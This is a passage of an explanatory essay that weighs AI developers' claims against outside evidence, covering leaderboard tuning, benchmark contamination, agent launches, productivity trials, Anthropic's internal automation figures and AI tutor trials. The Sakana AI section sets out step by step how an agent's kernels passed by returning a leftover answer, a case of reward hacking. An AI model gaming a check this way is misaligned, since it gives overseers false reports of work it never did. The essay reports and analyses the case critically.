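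Singh and colleagues tested the effect on the real site by entering the same model twice under different names. The two copies were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model were rated 1059 and 1097. Most of the 95% intervals extended about 20 points either side of the rating, which implies a standard error of about 11 points. The best of ten identical entries would then gain about 17 points by luck, by the arithmetic above, and the best of 27 would gain about 22.

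The paper's simulations show larger gains, but its summaries of them are inconsistent. One passage gives about 100 points for ten variants and another about 50 points for twenty. Gains that large require variants that really differ, and part of the gain is then legitimate because voters do prefer the variant the developer picks. Nobody outside Meta and LMArena knows the 27 private ratings, so outsiders can't calculate the effect on Llama 4. Most of the paper's authors work for Cohere, a smaller developer that competes on the same ranking. They disclose this, and the experiment with identical copies requires little trust in them, because overlapping intervals of that width would produce such differences anyway.

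A developer can also train a model to produce answers that the site's voters prefer. Singh and colleagues trained models on different proportions of data from the site and tested them on ArenaHard, a separate test designed to imitate the site. The model's win rate rose from 23.5% with none of this data to 49.9% when it made up 70% of the training mix, although the model improved little on other tasks. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data the site produced.

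### New questions in mathematics

In 2023, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming contest site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones. This was an early sign of memorisation, though the recent problems might also have been harder.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, in the style of GSM8k, then a standard test of school arithmetic. They took unusual care to rule out a difference in difficulty between the two sets. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two models that predated GSM8k also did about equally well on both sets.

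The worst models scored 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8k, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's questions word for word tended to drop more, which suggests that memorisation was part of the cause. The leading models of the time dropped little or not at all. Zhang and colleagues think this is because a strong enough model learns to do the arithmetic even if it has also seen the answers. Even the overfitted models had learned something, since Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

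Mathematics competitions supply new questions every year, and MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, runs models on them soon after they appear. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, using human contestants' results to adjust for differences in difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than their 2025 results would predict, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller on a less famous contest, the Harvard-MIT tournament. Even the 2025 AIME was not entirely new, because eight of its 30 problems resembled ones already online.

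The best-known result from this group concerns the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for full proofs. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested leading models on the contest's six problems within hours of the problems' release, and added more models later. Each model tried each problem four times, and two experienced judges marked every answer out of 7. Seven of the eleven models scored below 5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 25%, and the highest score, 30%, went to a version of DeepSeek-R1 from late May, two months after the contest. Nearly every answer included a claim that the problem had been solved.

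The olympiad results are weak evidence that high mathematics scores came from memory, though many people treated them as conclusive. The questions were new, but the models also had to write proofs, whereas developers had mostly reported results on contests such as the AIME, where only the final number counts. Balunovic and colleagues say that reasoning models' results on older contests of that kind carried over well to new ones. The olympiad results did refute a broader reading of the launch scores, that a model which matches top contestants at finding answers can also prove them correct.

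Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* also objects that models such as o3-mini already had much of what they needed to solve several of the problems, and that small improvements would be enough. That was roughly what happened. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% on the 2026 olympiad and GPT-5.5 scored 98.2%. Three language models marked the proofs, then the team reviewed every solution by hand.

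Results from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad are similar. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) records that Claude Fable 5 completed all six problems, which appeared after its training data ended. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that an Nvidia system took part officially and scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal threshold. Nvidia's own AI markers had approved solutions to two problems for which the official graders gave one point each.

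### Altered coding tasks in 2026

The gap on fresh questions has largely closed for the best models in competition mathematics, but it has not closed everywhere. MaxxBench, a 2026 test by Lo and Lo, takes 89 tasks from DeepSWE, the benchmark that replaced SWE-Bench Pro in Artificial Analysis's index, and changes the requirements or the starting code. It updates the hidden tests to match. The team behind *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* ran two recent Chinese models on both versions in the same harness:

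| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 |

If the two sets of results were independent, the standard error of each drop would be 6 or 7 points. The real error should be smaller because each altered task is paired with its original, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the drops. It is harder to rule out that the altered tasks are more difficult. Some changes are trivial, such as requiring file names in lower case, but the team reports no check with human programmers like the one for GSM1k. Testing an older model that had never seen DeepSWE would also have helped show whether the changes added difficulty.

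A different benchmark provides more direct evidence of leakage for Kimi. One task in Terminal-Bench is to write a piece of music in four-part harmony, and the instructions don't specify how high or low each voice may go. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. While solving 63 tasks normally, it mentioned apparent hidden requirements in nine, and its predecessor did so in one. An automatic judge made these counts, so some of the nine may be reasonable guesses, but exact vocal ranges are hard to guess.

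Other recent tests with new questions support the reply that strong models keep their scores. MathArena now writes questions every month from new research papers, and Dekoninck and colleagues find that scores on editions from before and after a model's release are "almost always very consistent". *Beyond Benchmarks* lists five models' scores on the September and October questions. Four lose between 1 and 7 points, including GPT-6.1 Sol, which goes from 91.5% to 90.4%. The fifth, Kimi K3.1 Pro, falls from 64.2% to 45.7%, but each edition has only about 50 questions, so that drop could still be chance.

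*FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can rediscover published scientific findings, also shows no consistent advantage on findings that predate a model's training cutoff. But it has only 40 tasks, and the uncertainties are wide enough to hide a sizeable effect.

The clearest example in the developers' favor comes from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) tests models on problems from three years of the contest to look for contamination. The 2026 problems came out after the models had finished training, and many models do worst on them, but Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra score 100% on all three years.

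## Do claims about AI agents hold up in real work?

An AI agent is a language model running in software that lets it do a job in many steps, such as reading files, writing code, running it and fixing what fails. Launch claims about agents tend to be broader than benchmark scores. A company may call its agent a software engineer, or present a browser as written by agents alone. Outsiders usually test these claims on their own tasks, so the gap between claim and result often can't be measured in percentage points.

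### Devin

Cognition, an American start-up, launched Devin in March 2024, calling it the first AI software engineer. The company said Devin was a tireless teammate that could carry out engineering jobs involving thousands of decisions, and released a video of it doing a paid job from the freelance site Upwork. Cognition also reported that Devin had solved 13.86% of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, the larger set from which SWE-bench Verified was later drawn. The best earlier system working without help had solved about 2%.

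Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, went through the Upwork video step by step. The customer had asked for instructions on running a model on a cloud server. Devin did something else, and some of the bugs it fixed were in code it had just written.

Answer.AI, a small research company, used Devin for a month after it went on general sale and described the results in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025). The team gave it 20 tasks, which included starting new projects, doing research and changing existing code. Devin failed at 14 and succeeded at 3, and the other 3 were inconclusive. The team's first two attempts succeeded and made Devin look promising, but only one of the other 18 tasks clearly succeeded. The team was more frustrated by the time it spent trying to rescue failing tasks than by the failures themselves. A Stanford researcher who had used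 Devin to prepare a code release wrote in *Hands-on Experience with Devin* that Answer.AI's account "immediately resonated".

Three successes in 20 tasks is 15%, very close to Cognition's own benchmark score of 13.86%. The match is partly luck, because the tasks were different and the sample was so small that the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 38%. Still, a buyer who relied on the benchmark score rather than the word "teammate" would have had roughly the right expectations.

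Devin has probably improved a lot since then. In a text republished by its business partner WWT, Cognition says customers accept twice the share of Devin's proposed code changes that they did a year earlier. Customers may also have learned which jobs to give Devin, which would raise the rate even if Devin had stayed the same.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced an agent that rewrites kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on graphics chips. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), the company reported speed-ups as high as 10 to 100 times over the versions in PyTorch, a standard software library for AI. The agent improved 186 of 250 kernels, but the median speed-up among them was only 1.52 times.

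Outsiders examined the fastest kernels and found that some of them were not doing the calculation. The fault was in the code that checked the agent's work:

1. The checking code runs the PyTorch version and leaves the correct answer in the chip's memory.
2. It then runs the agent's kernel, which should calculate the same answer.
3. A kernel that skips the calculation can return the answer already in memory.
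4. The two answers match, so the kernel passes, and the timer records an enormous speed-up.

Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, reported that one kernel with a claimed speed-up of 150 times was about three times slower than the standard version once the bug was fixed. Sakana AI apologised, repaired the checking code and promised a revised paper. In a statement that appears in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company also said the agent could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks.

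Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task. An agent that tries thousands of kernels and keeps the fastest is especially prone to it, because the search favors kernels that exploit mistakes in the timing or checking as well as kernels that are really faster. An outsider who re-ran Sakana AI's tests with the company's own checking code would have confirmed the false results. Outsiders found the fault quickly because the company had published the kernels.

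### Cursor's browser and the Bun port

In January 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, described an experiment in which hundreds of agents worked on one project at once. Planning agents created tasks, other agents carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was finished. One result was FastRender, a web browser with more than a million lines of code. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

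The code was public, so others tried to build it. Two days after the announcement, the programmer behind the blog emsh.cat (2026) searched the project's history and could not find one version that compiled cleanly. The project's own automatic builds were failing too. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) described trying it a few days later and getting it to display web pages, with some glitches. Truell's modest phrase was about right by then, but probably not on the day of the announcement.

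The critic then used a single agent for three days to build a rival browser, which has 20,000 lines of code and displays ordinary pages. Willison tried it on his own site and called it "really impressive" in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (2026). FastRender had about 1.6 million lines, 80 times as many, although Cursor was attempting more, including an engine for running JavaScript. The small browser supports the broad claim that agents can write a working browser. It also suggests that Cursor's line count is a poor measure of how much its agents had achieved.

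A larger claim from the same year has held up better. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The old version had about 535,000 lines, and the work took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so this is a developer's claim about its own model.

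Outsiders can check most of the claims about the port, because the code is public and the dates of the changes are on record. A port is also easier to judge than a new browser, since the old program shows what the new one should do with any input. Readers depend mainly on Sumner's account for how often he had to step in, which is harder to establish.

### Do programmers finish their work sooner?

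A demonstration can't show whether an agent saves people time. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known figure on this, from an experiment with GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. Programmers with Copilot finished a task in 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it. Most of the researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft, but they decided at random which programmers got Copilot, which makes the result much stronger evidence than a customer's testimonial.

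Two years later, METR ran a randomised field trial and got the opposite result. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

| | Copilot experiment | METR trial |
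|---|---|---|
| When | 2022 | Early 2025 |
| People | 95 freelance programmers | 16 experienced open-source developers |
| Work | One small web server, written from nothing | 246 jobs from the developers' own to-do lists |
| Familiarity with the code | None, since it was new | Usually several years |
| Main tool | Copilot, which suggested the next lines | Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet |
| Change in time | −55.8% | +19% |
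| 95% interval | −89% to −21% | +2% to +39% |

The two results are compatible because they concern different work. A small web server is a standard exercise, and the model's training data included many like it. A freelancer without Copilot has to look up details that the model can supply at once, while a developer who has maintained a project for years already knows most of them. The model has no access to the project's unwritten rules, so the developer has to check and correct its code, and in METR's trial this took more time than the model saved.

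The tools also differed, which makes the contrast more surprising, because the developers who slowed down used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a far stronger model than the one in the original Copilot. The kind of task and the developers' experience therefore probably account for most of the difference. A firm can't estimate its own saving from either figure unless its work resembles one of these two settings, and a vendor that applied the 55.8% figure to programming in general would be going well beyond the experiment.

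METR's first trial is now dated as evidence about AI tools. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which covered AI from late 2025. Developers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change.

These estimates are probably too low. To measure how much time AI saves, METR has to make developers do a random half of their tasks without it, and many no longer want to. Some stayed out of the trial, and others held back the tasks on which they would most miss AI. That leaves mainly the people and tasks for which AI makes the least difference. METR concluded that AI likely did speed up these developers, but that it can't tell by how much because of this selection, and it is redesigning the study. Randomised trials may become harder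 to run as the tools become more useful.

Surveys avoid this problem, but people misjudge their own speed, as METR found in 2025. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), technical workers reported a median speed-up of 3 times and an increase of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, and METR suspects that they had its earlier findings in mind.

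### Freelance jobs and professional tasks

Two benchmarks from late 2025 try to measure whether AI can do paid work outside programming, and their headline scores are very far apart.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tests models on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal memo or filling in a financial spreadsheet. People with long experience in each occupation wrote the tasks. An expert from the same occupation compares the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which the expert judges the model's work to be at least as good. The best result at launch was 47.6%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and, in March 2026, 83.0% for GPT-5.4.

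The Remote Labor Index comes from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. It tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. The index's main measure is the automation rate, which the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines as the share of projects in which human evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at first scored 2.5%, or 6 projects. Eight months later, in mid-2026, the top score was 16%, or about 38 projects, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

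Stronger models have come out since both top scores were set, so today's scores are probably higher. But the 83% and the 16% date from within a few months of each other, and both tests define success as matching a professional, so the difference must come mostly from the kind of work tested. GDPval's tasks usually end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, which language models produce easily. Many of the freelance projects need 3D models, edited video or sound, so the agent has to operate specialised software and judge whether the result looks or sounds right. A single corrupt file can also make the whole delivery useless to a client.

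The projects are also long. Scale AI gives a median of 11.5 hours of professional work and a median price of $200. Dividing the totals in Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* and The Decoder's article by the 240 projects gives higher averages, around 25 hours and $600. So a minority of large projects accounts for much of the money. The automation rate counts each project equally, so an agent that completes 16% of the projects could be doing much less than 16% of the work by value if it mainly succeeds at the small ones.

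In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both tests and concluded that progress on them will go along with real usefulness, but that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over a whole profession. The tasks come with a written description of what the client wants, whereas in most jobs finding that out is part of the work.

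### Anthropic's figures on its own work

The boldest recent claims about agents concern work inside the companies that make them. Anthropic stated in its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). In a separate publication, the company said Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August. Outsiders can't re-run either measurement because both depend on private records.

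Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains how the company calculated an earlier version of the code figure. In May 2026, more than 80% of the lines merged into its codebase came from Claude. Software traces merged lines to Claude where it can, and the share is those lines divided by all merged lines. Anthropic considers this conservative. The tracing misses some of Claude's lines, and other software generated some of the rest, so people typed even less than the remaining 20%. Anthropic's leaders had already been saying 90% or more, but they also counted scripts and experimental code. It isn't clear which method Anthropic used for the September figure, so the rise from 80% to 90% may be partly a change of method.

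The claim is plausible, but the share of lines Claude writes doesn't measure its share of the work, because people still decide what to build and review the code. Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". According to the news site Infobae, the October filing put code per engineer in the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 level. Engineers' real output can hardly have risen more than fivefold in one quarter, so either the two documents count code differently or the number of lines has become a poor measure of useful work.

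If an engineer spends 40% of the week writing code and Claude makes that part instant, the same work takes 60% of the time, a speed-up of 1.67 times. The engineer would then also produce only 1.67 times as much code. Since the real increase was 8 times, engineers must have changed how they work to use much more code than before. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put the eightfold increase into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that researchers' output had more than doubled. He assumed that each line is as good and as concise as before 2025, which is doubtful when code takes almost no effort to write, and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with him.

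Anthropic's staff gave a higher estimate in a March 2026 poll of 130 employees. The median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with the company's best model as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed.

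The 26% comes from a more elaborate process, which IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes:

1. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its work logs, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026.
2. It sorted them into a tree with 542 nodes, of which 378 are the most detailed kinds of task.
3. Claude investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI does.
4. A separate copy of Claude rated each kind on a scale from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, in which AI works with no people at all.

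The scale comes from Epoch AI's first attempt to list the tasks that make up AI research. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none of the work reached AL5.

The obvious weakness is that Claude rates its own contribution, partly from records it may have helped write. The result also depends on the cut-off for leadership. More than 90% of the work was rated as collaboration or above, so about 64% reached collaboration but not leadership. If many tasks are close to the cut-off, a slightly more generous rater could raise the 26% to 40%, and a slightly stricter one could lower it to 15%. The jump from under 1% may likewise reflect many tasks crossing the cut-off at about the same time, after a more gradual change in how people work.

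The choice of cases can affect the result as much as the choice of judge. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked its models for a better next step. Another copy of Claude preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of them. Anthropic reports in a footnote that the models did better only about 20% of the time on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well.

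In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an automated research intern, able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that the overall pace of research probably wasn't rising as fast as its counts of code and experiments.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

One outside group, METR, has seen some of the private evidence. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team reviewed test results for unreleased models, data on computing and staff, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and whether AI was the reason. It was not trying to reproduce the 90% or the 26%.

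METR estimated that one developer's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and that growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, AI assistance alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. The estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

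Readers can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that most of the evidence METR found most informative was redacted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that with the public models alone, one could still argue that ability jumped once, with no lasting change of pace. The results of Anthropic's internal models rule that out.

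In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of 2. In a fuller report that it kept private, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure was plausibly higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. Developers don't usually publish the lower number, but a large figure that would help a company sell a coding agent is unwelcome in a report on risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of that time was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

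### Forecasts that rest on one company's data

Forecasters already use these figures. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. This is probably METR's estimate for Anthropic, which came out five days earlier.

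A forecast of this kind depends heavily on the speed-up. A milestone that would take 24 months at the old pace takes 12 months at twice the pace and 17 at 1.4 times. At the two ends of METR's range, 1.1 and 2.9 times, it takes 22 and 8 months. If better AI then speeds up research further, the dates move closer together and nearer to the present, but only if there is no bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power. METR saw no obvious bottleneck for the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

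The writer Benjamin Todd used the automation ratings instead. He extended Anthropic's graph and projected that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that this agreed with the results of other methods. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if those methods also rely on Anthropic's internal data, because an error in the data would affect all of them.

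Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the outside evaluators Anthropic has promised to let into the company will also monitor such measurements. Outsiders can check public code without anyone's permission. Epoch AI studied the repository of OpenAI's Codex and had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced work estimated to take such an engineer more than 24 hours. These estimates come from AI models and may be wrong, but anyone can check them against the same code.

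## Do AI tutors teach as well as their makers say?

Companies that sell AI tutors say that students learn more with them, and field trials can test this claim directly. Researchers have also tested earlier teaching programmes for decades. The makers paid for some of these trials and independent researchers ran others, so comparing them can show how much the result depends on who does the testing.

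### Effect sizes and the developer effect

Trials of teaching use many different tests, so researchers convert the results to a common unit, the effect size:

effect size = (average score with the programme − average score without it) / standard deviation of the scores.

Suppose two classes take a maths test on which scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The class with an AI tutor averages 63 and the other class averages 60. The effect size is the 3-point difference divided by 15, or 0.2. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 moves a student from the 50th percentile to the 58th. An effect of 0.1 moves the student to the 54th, and 0.3 to the 62nd. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) gives an average effect of roughly 0.3 for tutoring by people and a range of 0.05 to 0.20 for maths practice software.

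*Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) found that trials run or commissioned by developers showed substantially larger effects, on average, than independent trials did. The trials came from the What Works Clearinghouse, the US Department of Education's archive of reviewed research on teaching programmes. An earlier version of the analysis covered roughly 170 studies in reading and maths, the oldest from 1984, according to The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research*.

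Wolf and colleagues looked into whether developers pay for trials only when they have a good programme, and found evidence that the developers' programmes were not simply more effective, according to the abstract in Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021).

As with benchmark scores, selective publication could produce the same pattern even if every trial is run honestly. If a programme has a true effect of 0.1 and each trial has a standard error of 0.1, a trial's estimate is statistically significant only above about 0.2, which happens about one time in six. If the developer publishes only those trials, the published effects will average 0.25, two and a half times the true effect.

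The choice of test can also favour the programme. A later review of 373 studies from the same archive, which EdCentral summarises, separated tests written by a programme's developer or the study's researchers from tests written by others. The same lessons can look much more effective on a developer's test because it may cover exactly what the programme teaches, while a standardised test covers the whole subject.

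### Cognitive Tutor

American schools were using Carnegie Learning's Cognitive Tutor to teach algebra two decades before ChatGPT. The What Works Clearinghouse (2009) reviewed 14 studies of it and found only one that met its standards. That study compared ten classrooms using Cognitive Tutor with nine using another curriculum, in three junior high schools in Oklahoma.

By then the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had begun a much larger randomised trial with money from the Department of Education. It eventually covered 147 schools in seven states. According to EdSurge's *The Nature of Big Edtech Research* (2013), the trial took seven years and cost six million dollars.

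In the first year, test scores did not differ significantly between schools with and without Cognitive Tutor. In the second year, high schools using it did better, with an effect size of about 0.2. The estimate for middle schools was similar but not statistically significant. The Institute of Education Sciences, the department's research arm, said this may be because there were fewer students. The clearinghouse later reviewed the high-school results in *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at scale* (2016) and decided they met its standards without reservations.

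The trial is good evidence that the course can work, though it found no clear gain in the first year. It tested the whole course, which combines a textbook with the software, so it can't show how much of the 0.2 gain came from the software.

The reason for the gain is also uncertain. The theory behind such software is that students learn best if they master each topic before starting the next. Sales and Pane (2018) checked the software's logs from the trial and found that students often moved on without showing mastery and worked through units out of order. Students did this much more in the second year, when the effect was larger.

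### Usage, practice scores and later tests

The makers of tutors built on language models often publish usage data, which they can collect from the first day. Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free lessons and exercises, reported in *Learning in the Open* that students had interacted with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, over 108 million times since 2023. It reported in the same post that only around 15% of students with access to Khanmigo engage with it. Even heavy use would show only that students like a tutor or that their teachers require it.

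Practice scores can overstate how much students learn from an AI tutor, because the AI's help can raise the scores directly. Bastani and colleagues ran a trial with about 1,000 high school students in Turkey, which Walker, Fesler and colleagues summarise in a Stanford University review. Students who practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did better than other students during practice, but 17% worse on an exam without AI. A version that gave hints and withheld answers largely avoided this harm. A company that published only the practice scores could have truthfully reported an improvement, even though students who used the ordinary chatbot had learned less.

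Khan Academy tracks "next-item correctness", or whether a student who has just had help solves the next problem on the same skill without help. It describes this as "a direct measure of independent learning transfer". This measure is better than a score earned with the AI's help, but it covers only the same skill in the same session.

In an experiment that Oreopoulos and Low describe, access to an AI tutor made students more accurate on the next question, but the effect on a short test a week later was small and imprecise. Walker and colleagues summarise what appears to be the same experiment, with 6,997 students in 20 American schools. They add that the AI tutor slowed students down, so they completed fewer questions.

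Students' opinions are also a poor guide to how much they learn. The Stanford review includes a trial in England in which 344 students aged 14 and 15 studied texts with a chatbot, by taking notes, or with both. They preferred the chatbot to note-taking and thought it helped more, but those who used only the chatbot learned the least. Experts' opinions may be more reliable, but they don't measure learning either. Google Cloud, for example, advertises that evaluators "significantly preferred" the teaching quality of LearnLM, Google's family of models for education.

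### Khanmigo

Khan Academy had early access to GPT-4 and launched Khanmigo in 2023, amid predictions that AI tutors would transform education. Khanmigo appears in a chat window beside the exercises and asks guiding questions instead of giving answers.

Oreopoulos and Low tested Khan Academy with Khanmigo for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use it. Students in those grades who were behind in maths used it in their daily remedial sessions. In the other grades, students who were behind had their usual remedial lessons, which in 14 of the schools included other practice software. The study measured results with the MAP test, a standardised maths test that the district already gave to all students each term.

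Khan Academy helped with access to the platform's data, but its founder, Sal Khan, confirms that it had no part in designing or running the trial. Charities and research councils paid for the trial.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on all assigned students | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Standard error | 0.035 | 0.041 | 0.035 |
| Estimated effect on students still in remedial sessions | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

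The 95% interval for the programme's effect across both years runs from about −0.01 to 0.13 standard deviations per school year, so it probably helped a little. A licence costs about $15 per student per year, so even a small gain is good value.

There is little sign that the AI tutor caused the gain. In the second year, the assigned students practised on Khan Academy for an average of 10.8 hours. Earlier research on the platform without AI found a gain of 0.0047 standard deviations per hour in an average classroom, and 0.0086 in classrooms where students mastered skills most efficiently. At those rates, 10.8 hours of practice without AI would produce a gain of between 0.05 and 0.09, and the actual gain was 0.08.

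How students used Khanmigo probably explains this result. Of the students whose messages Oreopoulos and Low could match to their exercises, 96% tried Khanmigo at least once. But the typical student sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Many of the messages were just answers to Khanmigo's questions or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The trial therefore fairly tests giving students access to Khanmigo, but it provides little evidence of how much a student would learn by talking to it at length.

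In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan calls the 0.14 estimate "the number I want to anchor on" and argues that 0.06 and 0.08 understate the benefit. He has a point, because about two in five of the assigned students had left the remedial sessions by the end and no longer used the programme there. But he is wrong that the researchers isolated the students who stayed. They divided the effect on all assigned students by the share still taking part, roughly 0.6. This assumes that students who left kept no benefit from their earlier practice. If they kept some, 0.14 is too high.

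More importantly, the 0.14 figure, like the lower ones, covers the whole programme, so it is no better as evidence for the AI tutor. Khan, who heads the organisation that offers Khanmigo, accepts that students used it infrequently. In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, he says that the first version did not change learning as much as many had hoped.

### LearnLM and Eedi

The best-known result for LearnLM comes from a trial by its own makers. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) tested LearnLM with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. Eedi runs a maths platform where students answer multiple-choice questions and can chat with human tutors.

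When a student got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform gave one of three kinds of help: a pre-written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat in which LearnLM drafted every message. A human tutor checked each draft before the student saw it. Students then retried the question, and if they got it wrong again, they had two attempts at a similar one. They later moved on to the next unit.

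| Outcome | Hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| At least one right answer after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Right on the first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Eedi announced that the combination of AI and human tutors "measurably boosts student learning". The evidence supports this well if the comparison is with hints. The more striking claim, that the combination beats human tutors working alone, depends on the 5.5-point difference in the last row, which has a 95% interval of −1.4 to +12.4 points. The team puts the chance that LearnLM was better at 93.6% and calls its advantage clear, but "clear" is too strong when the interval includes zero. Eedi was more careful in its newsletter, *AI in education 7*, where it called the trial "a small first study" and not definitive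 proof.

The table also shows that the human tutors' advantage over hints depends heavily on the outcome measured. It was 26 points when students tried the same question again, but only 4.5 points on the first question of the next unit. A student who has just discussed a question with a tutor can often answer it without having learned much that carries over. The next unit's question is a better measure, but it is a single multiple-choice question on Eedi's own platform. The trial had no separate test at the end.

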